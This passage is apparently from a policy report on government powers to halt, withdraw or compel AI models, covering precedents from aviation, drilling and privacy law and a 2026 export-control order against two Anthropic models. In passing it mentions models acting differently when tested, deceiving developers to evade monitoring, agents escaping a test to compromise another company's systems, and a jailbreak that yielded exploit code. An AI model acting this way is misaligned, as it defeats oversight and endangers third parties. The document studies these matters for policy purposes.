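Aviation regulators have used stop orders more than almost anyone else. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, the European regulator a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, all before anyone had established the cause of the second crash. The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect immediately. It allowed planes already in the air to fly to their next planned landing but not to take off again.

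Investigators traced the crashes largely to flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors. Officials from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then spent nine days evaluating the proposed pilot training, according to FAA updates (2020).

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to complete the required repairs and training before returning their planes to service, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA also kept the job of certifying each newly built plane instead of delegating it to Boeing. Levin (2020) reported that the grounding had lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in US history, and that Boeing's shares had lost half their value. Part of that loss was due to the pandemic.

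The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. The planes could return once Boeing proved that it had removed the danger, even if the accident investigations were unfinished. This worked because the FAA had certified the design and knew how to test a repair. An AI regulator would find it much harder to test a repair, because retraining can suppress a dangerous behaviour without removing it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Without an agreed test for returning a system to use, the length of the halt depends mostly on negotiation.

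A recall can also leave a product in use. When the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company added warnings and restrictions through a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could make the same kind of change within hours. California took stronger action against the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, suspending its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

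### A drilling ban that a judge cancelled

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf for six months. Hornbeck, which provides ships and services to offshore drillers, sued with several other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana granted them a preliminary injunction against the halt (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, 2010).

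Feldman thought the companies would probably prove that the moratorium was arbitrary and capricious. According to ELR's case summary, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), he found no evidence that Salazar had weighed safety against the policy of developing offshore leases or considered any alternatives. The department had also assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium during the appeal because the department had not shown that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm otherwise.

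On 12 July Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another with much the same effect. Feldman held the department in contempt the following February, as ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011) records. In 2013 the appeals court reversed the contempt finding, which had come with an award of more than $500,000 in legal fees. The injunction had forbidden the department to enforce the first moratorium, but not to issue a second. A developer that defeats a badly reasoned stop order could likewise receive a better-reasoned one three weeks later.

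The moratorium also did economic harm. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast and a 71% fall in deepwater permits, though the moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the spill.

The 737 MAX grounding and the drilling moratorium suggest how broad an AI stop order could safely be. Every 737 MAX carried the same software, so a fault in it affected all of them, whereas drilling rigs have different equipment and crews. Copies of an AI model are identical, so an order against one model after a serious incident would resemble the grounding. An order against every frontier model because one developer's agents had escaped from a test would be much more like the moratorium. To justify it, the agency would need evidence about the other developers' models and an explanation of why a narrower order would not be enough.

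### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to destroy AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used its customers' pictures to train a face-recognition model without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC gave the company 90 days to delete the face data and any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with that data.

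The FTC used the same remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A court order in February 2024 gave the company 45 days to delete the images and every model derived from them. It also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

Both companies settled. If a company contests the case, the FTC must prove it, and the FTC's own final orders normally take effect only after 60 days, and the company can appeal them. This power takes much longer to use than the FAA's. It also depends on how the company obtained its data or treated its customers, not on how dangerous the model is.

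If a frontier developer had trained a model partly on data it collected illegally from children, the wording of the Everalbum order would cover the whole model, even if that data was a tiny fraction of the total. The developer would argue that destroying a model worth billions of dollars was disproportionate, an argument neither settlement tested. It could offer to retrain the model or delete only the data.

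Everalbum and Rite Aid had to swear under penalty of perjury that they had complied with their deletion orders, but a hidden copy of a model would be hard to find, and a copy that someone has trained further may be hard to recognise. An agency can also reverse its own order. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing company, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set that order aside, saying it burdened AI innovation.

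### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. EU data-protection law lets such an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, and a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

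OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, including a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal. The sequence resembled the grounding of the 737 MAX, but OpenAI mostly had to change its notices and sign-up process rather than the model.

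The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and the order could not stop other people from running their own copies of it.

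Italy could not easily repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI. The company has since set up its European base in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority now leads on most questions about how it processes data in the EU. Other national authorities can still act alone in an emergency, but their orders can last no more than three months.

### The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

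Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The Commission can act where this is "necessary and appropriate", even if no one has been injured.

Under the Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Act does not expressly attach this condition to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the more drastic measure. A developer would argue that withdrawal needs at least as much evidence, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support that argument.

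The Commission would typically first ask for documents and evaluate the model, and it can demand access to the model to do so. Its AI Office might then open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It normally gives the provider at least ten working days to respond before making the request, but it can skip that wait in an emergency.

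The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it by interim order. To get that order, the provider must show urgency, usually by proving serious and irreparable harm.

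The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, so there is little precedent for their use. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations under the Act. The power covers only a model's availability on the EU market. The Commission could not use it to stop a training run, and a developer that withdrew a model from the EU could keep selling it elsewhere.

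The Act separately requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A company using such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

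### Korea's emergency shutdown and the other binding powers

Under Article 60 of South Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

However, the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism. An agency could therefore demand that a developer use a mechanism the developer never had to install. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share it and none has an organisation dedicated to using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into emergency shutdown but does not require companies to build the mechanism.

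The table sets out the main powers that Perez found in AI laws for officials to order a halt.

| Law | Who can give the order | When | What the order can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act | National market authorities | An AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most |
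| Korea's 2020 informatization law | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause to refuse |
| Korea's AI law | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a violation | An end to the violation, or its correction |
| Vietnam's AI law | Competent state agencies | After a serious incident, when necessary | Suspension, recall or reassessment |
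| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Suspension of the service |

China's rules mainly concern illegal content. Regulators can suspend a chatbot that spreads it, but the rules do not cover how to stop a model that resists control.

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements. Five are the laws in the table, the sixth is another set of Chinese rules, from 2026, for AI services that imitate people, and the seventh is California's AI Transparency Act. The Act requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. The licensee must then stop using the system, but others can continue to use it.

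The count of seven in forty somewhat understates what the law provides, because Perez counted thirteen very similar state laws on companion chatbots separately and included several voluntary codes and company policies. If the chatbot laws counted as one, the count would be seven in 28. That is still a minority, and none of the seven sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may restart.

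### American state laws without a stop power

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply specifically to frontier developers. They rely on reports, audits and fines.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
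| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

Fines can reach $1 million per violation under the California law and $1 million for a first violation under New York's. These are small sums for a company that spends billions of dollars on a model.

Under both California's and New York's laws, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The developer would have to report such an incident, but even then neither law would authorise the official who received the report to order the model offline.

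Reports can still help someone else get a system halted. An attorney general can use a developer's published safety framework to establish what the company promised, and an incident report may show that it broke the promise. An independent audit could supply evidence that outsiders usually lack when they ask a judge to act. But each of these routes requires going to court, which brings delays that a stop order avoids.

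### What the states suing OpenAI want

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills introduced had not had a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

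Some of the requests are ordinary for a consumer-protection case. The states want OpenAI to disclose its products' risks clearly and stop practices they consider deceptive. Some want it to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). That would be narrower than the order against Everalbum if OpenAI could keep the models it had trained on the data. The states are also seeking penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

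Other requests concern how OpenAI develops its models. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states want a judge to bar OpenAI from building models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas has asked for a halt to the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. This request is understandable because OpenAI's agents have caused serious incidents during tests, but taken literally, it could also stop the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous.

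A judge would struggle to enforce an order requiring an AI model to be aligned with human values, because a company must be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do, and researchers do not agree on how to measure alignment. A dispute between Apple and the game company Epic shows how much the wording can matter. A judge ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the judge held it in contempt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction that does not mention the conduct at issue. If the Court decides that it cannot, vague orders against AI developers would be much harder to enforce.

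One of the complaints alleges that the public has already suffered irreparable harm and now faces a plausible threat of "civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The states can point to particular deaths and cyberattacks as evidence for the first claim, but the second raises the same problems of proof as the fears about CERN's collider.

Florida's motion of 28 September asks the court to impose restrictions before trial, including stopping OpenAI from suggesting that ChatGPT has human attributes it lacks and from letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged, WLRN reported. The state argues that it does not have to prove irreparable harm, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue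 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida had by then waited more than six weeks for a ruling on a temporary order, whereas an aviation regulator took three days to ground a product used worldwide.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez found few stops among the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently applied the rules to the rest. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

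Somebody or something stopped the system in 241 of the remaining 1,213:

- The company or organisation responsible did so in 76 cases.
- An agency or executive official ordered it in 58.
- A court ordered it in 41.
- A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34.
- A built-in technical cutoff worked in 32.

Public officials outside the courts therefore stopped fewer than 5% of the harmful systems in the study. But Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for instance, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in California. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident was recorded as having no stop.

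In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, nobody could have. Perez attributed 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. This split depends heavily on a coding rule that treated deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal problem. Another coder could reasonably have classified many of those cases as technical, because platforms cannot reliably screen out such content before it appears.

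Some of the coding was also less certain. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. After correcting for chance agreement, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

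Counting the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop to about 86%. The share for all AI systems could be much lower, because a system that someone quietly stops before it does damage is unlikely to be reported in the news.

Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped more often than ordinary tools, in 32% of cases against 18%. No stop was available in 35 cases, 30 of them because there was no technical means to stop such systems. Most of these 30 systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about the agents that frontier developers now deploy.

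The data also end before the largest incident of that kind, in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team stopped the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took four days to find out that they were its own.

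## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private letter to get two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. No American AI law lets an official take a model offline. The department instead used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had filters meant to block such work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters (*US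 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not restrict Americans' use of the models, but the foreign persons included some US residents and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it disabled both models for everyone that day.

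A developer would struggle to comply even if it checked its own users' passports, because many people use a model through their employer's software, which sends requests to the developer automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that they too could be in breach if a foreign employee or contractor used such software. The withdrawal also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was evaluating the models.

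Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but left Fable blocked, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable returned to users worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos remained restricted while Anthropic kept negotiating with officials over who else could have it, and in late July only approved American institutions had access, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

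### How export law might apply to a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, a section of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the bureau tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do this if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

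Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without publication or public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The recipient can apply for a licence, but under the regulation Lutnick cited, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

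To apply this to Fable, the government has to establish three things:

1. The model, or something it produces, is an item that export law covers. The likeliest category is "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use a product.
2. Giving someone access to the model exports that item. For a person abroad, the item has to leave the country. For a foreigner inside the United States, the government can rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to that person as an export to their home country. Permanent residents are exempt.
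3. There is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in one of the listed countries.

Model weights pass the first two steps most easily, since anyone who has them can run the model. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controlling the weights would restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers but not its customers, who never receive them. Such a control could also shut out some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

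### Does using a model export anything?

Someone in Paris who asks Fable a question gets an answer but doesn't see the source code or the weights, which stay on the company's servers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* section, letting a foreigner inspect an item releases technology only if the inspection reveals that technology. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough.

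BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

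The government's best reply is that the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. If a foreign user got Fable to write working attack code, Anthropic would have sent that user what might be information necessary to use a controlled cyber-weapon. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such an answer. This argument avoids any dispute about whether access to the model is a release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

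This argument supports controlling dangerous answers better than it supports blocking a whole model. Most of Fable's output has little to do with weapons, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest. Lutnick also imposed the licence requirement on the models rather than on particular answers, and did not identify any controlled product that the answers would help someone make.

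A weaker reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. If distillation transfers a model's abilities, selling access may slowly give the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly exempts that version. The comparison is fair for foreigners inside the United States, but it helps less with users abroad, because the exemption does not cover software that leaves the country.

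Anthropic might also have argued that export law exempts published software and that Fable was available to the public. But its better argument, that users never receive the model, would have made it hard to claim that the model had been published to them.

Lutnick's order was also broad, covering even Canadians and Britons, while the regulation is about military intelligence in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that a company unable to check nationality could not keep out a Russian intelligence officer either, and Anthropic's own explanation for the shutdown supports that. Still, that seems a better reason to require identity checks than to cut off every foreigner.

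Based on the published law, the government's claim looks strong for model weights, arguable for dangerous answers, and weak for ordinary use of a hosted model.

### What the government feared

Lutnick named a legal category of risk but gave no facts. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

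David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on the Friday of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had a few hours at most to respond.

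Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed only capabilities that other models already had. It later reported that every model it had tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If so, removing Fable took very little away from attackers, while depriving defenders of a useful tool. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

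Anthropic still changed the product, working with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Nobody outside the government can properly compare the two accounts, because the government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the old safeguards posing an unacceptable risk, although strong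 safeguards can still have one serious gap.

Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge, because Anthropic was already in litigation with it over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. The suspicion is understandable, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with similar abilities. But less than two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, which suggests that they were worried about more than one company.

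On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that it wanted Congress to give the government the power to block models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

### The voluntary route and GPT-5.6

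Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409, which sets out a gentler procedure. Agencies were to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might decline to take part.

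OpenAI took part before the framework existed. It showed federal agencies its GPT-5.6 models, and two White House offices asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

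OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what Altman called a collaborative back and forth and "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

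The official was probably right as a matter of law. In practice, the request delayed GPT-5.6's general release by 13 days, while the order kept Fable offline for 18. The request also gave officials finer control, since they could consider customers one at a time. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market. Because OpenAI agreed, there was no order to challenge in court.

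The same official cited Executive Order 14,409 as barring any mandatory licensing of AI models. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower. It provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore require an export licence ten days after the president signed the order without contradicting its wording. A developer could not have enforced the order anyway, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

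Kessler linked the two routes fairly plainly. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure.

### The threshold and the missing review

The regulation does not define "unacceptable risk" or set a minimum probability or size of harm, and it does not require BIS to weigh the risk against the damage the order would do. BIS only had to satisfy itself that the risk was unacceptable, whereas a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction would have had to show a court that irreparable harm was likely.

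On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the decision and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back.

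Unlike Boeing during the 737 MAX grounding, Anthropic had no published conditions to meet, so it had to negotiate. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he cited safeguards and the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models, assign staff to work alongside their testers, and provide significant computing power for government research. The order contained only one prohibition, but it helped to produce continuing supervision, which the regulation does not provide for.

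Milder measures might have been enough. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to assess the security of frontier models and proportionate remedies for security problems. In this case, a better filter eventually fixed the problem. If the government had had the legal power to require one by a deadline, it might not have needed to take the model away from anybody.

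Other agencies had no formal chance to object. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The four House members questioned whether this process was enough, because the Act requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

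The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review. A challenger therefore can't use that Act to argue that the order was arbitrary and capricious, the argument the offshore companies used to defeat the Gulf drilling moratorium. The challenger can still argue that BIS exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, and the doubts about whether access is an export would matter most to those arguments.

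One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a California company that makes software for lawyers, and it sued because its development team included Canadians working from Canada. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company could not regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Most people who sue over AI risk fail because they can't show a concrete injury of their own, but Legion had one. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records.

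As a result, no judge has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Another short order could escape review in the same way. Few courts would reach a final decision in 18 days, and a developer that needs officials' goodwill to get its model back has good reason not to sue them.

### The power since July

No court decision or published rule limited the power during the episode, and by late July the government had put nothing about it in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Because "is informed" letters are private, outsiders cannot be sure whether BIS has sent one to another AI developer, although a second worldwide shutdown would be hard to hide.

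In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to computing power, but not to models. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies, including Chinese-owned ones. BIS can also impose the requirement on individual companies by notifying them. Because the rule controls the chips, it does not settle whether someone who uses a hosted model has received an export. The same document formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some model weights on the control list and which BIS had already declined to enforce. That was BIS's only written rule on exporting models, but BIS has kept the letters.

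Like Italy's order against DeepSeek, those letters would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded, and a Chinese developer could ignore them. While Fable was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which American government evaluators said was probably the most capable model with freely downloadable weights at the time.

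## Compelled supply, seizure and state ownership

The June order stopped Anthropic from supplying its models to foreigners. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to make it supply a model on terms the company had refused. A government that wants more than supply can try to seize a developer's property or acquire shares in it, but it then needs clearer legal authority and usually much more money.

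### What the Defense Production Act lets a president demand

The Pentagon's threat relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. The Act's compulsory powers expire unless Congress extends them, as it has done many times. The extension in force at the time of the threat ran through September 2026, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

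Agencies routinely use the Act to make companies fill government orders first, and it protects those companies from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed. An AI developer would have to run the Pentagon's requests first whenever computing power was short. Nobody seriously disputes that the government could demand this.

Two other powers go much further. The president can require a company to accept a contract that it is able to fulfil but does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary for national defence. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise used allocation so rarely that courts have barely considered the limits of the power.

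To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Chips could meet that test. A model's weights fit it badly because the developer can copy them at almost no cost, and the scarce resource is the hardware needed to run them.

Wilfully disobeying an order under these powers is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

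The Act has milder uses too. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report on training runs, safety tests and weights, but President Trump later rescinded the order. In June 2026 Trump used a provision for voluntary agreements between companies to speed up munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

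### The same model on new terms, or a different model

The Pentagon did not say exactly what it would order Anthropic to do. It could have demanded the existing model without the contractual limits on its use, or demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks.

The government has a respectable argument for the first demand. The weights would stay the same and only the contract would change, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The regulations help Anthropic a little, since a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein, who later filed a court brief on Anthropic's side, calls the question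 contested but thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government. Anthropic had already given the military looser terms than its other customers, which makes it harder to argue that the terms and the model are inseparable.

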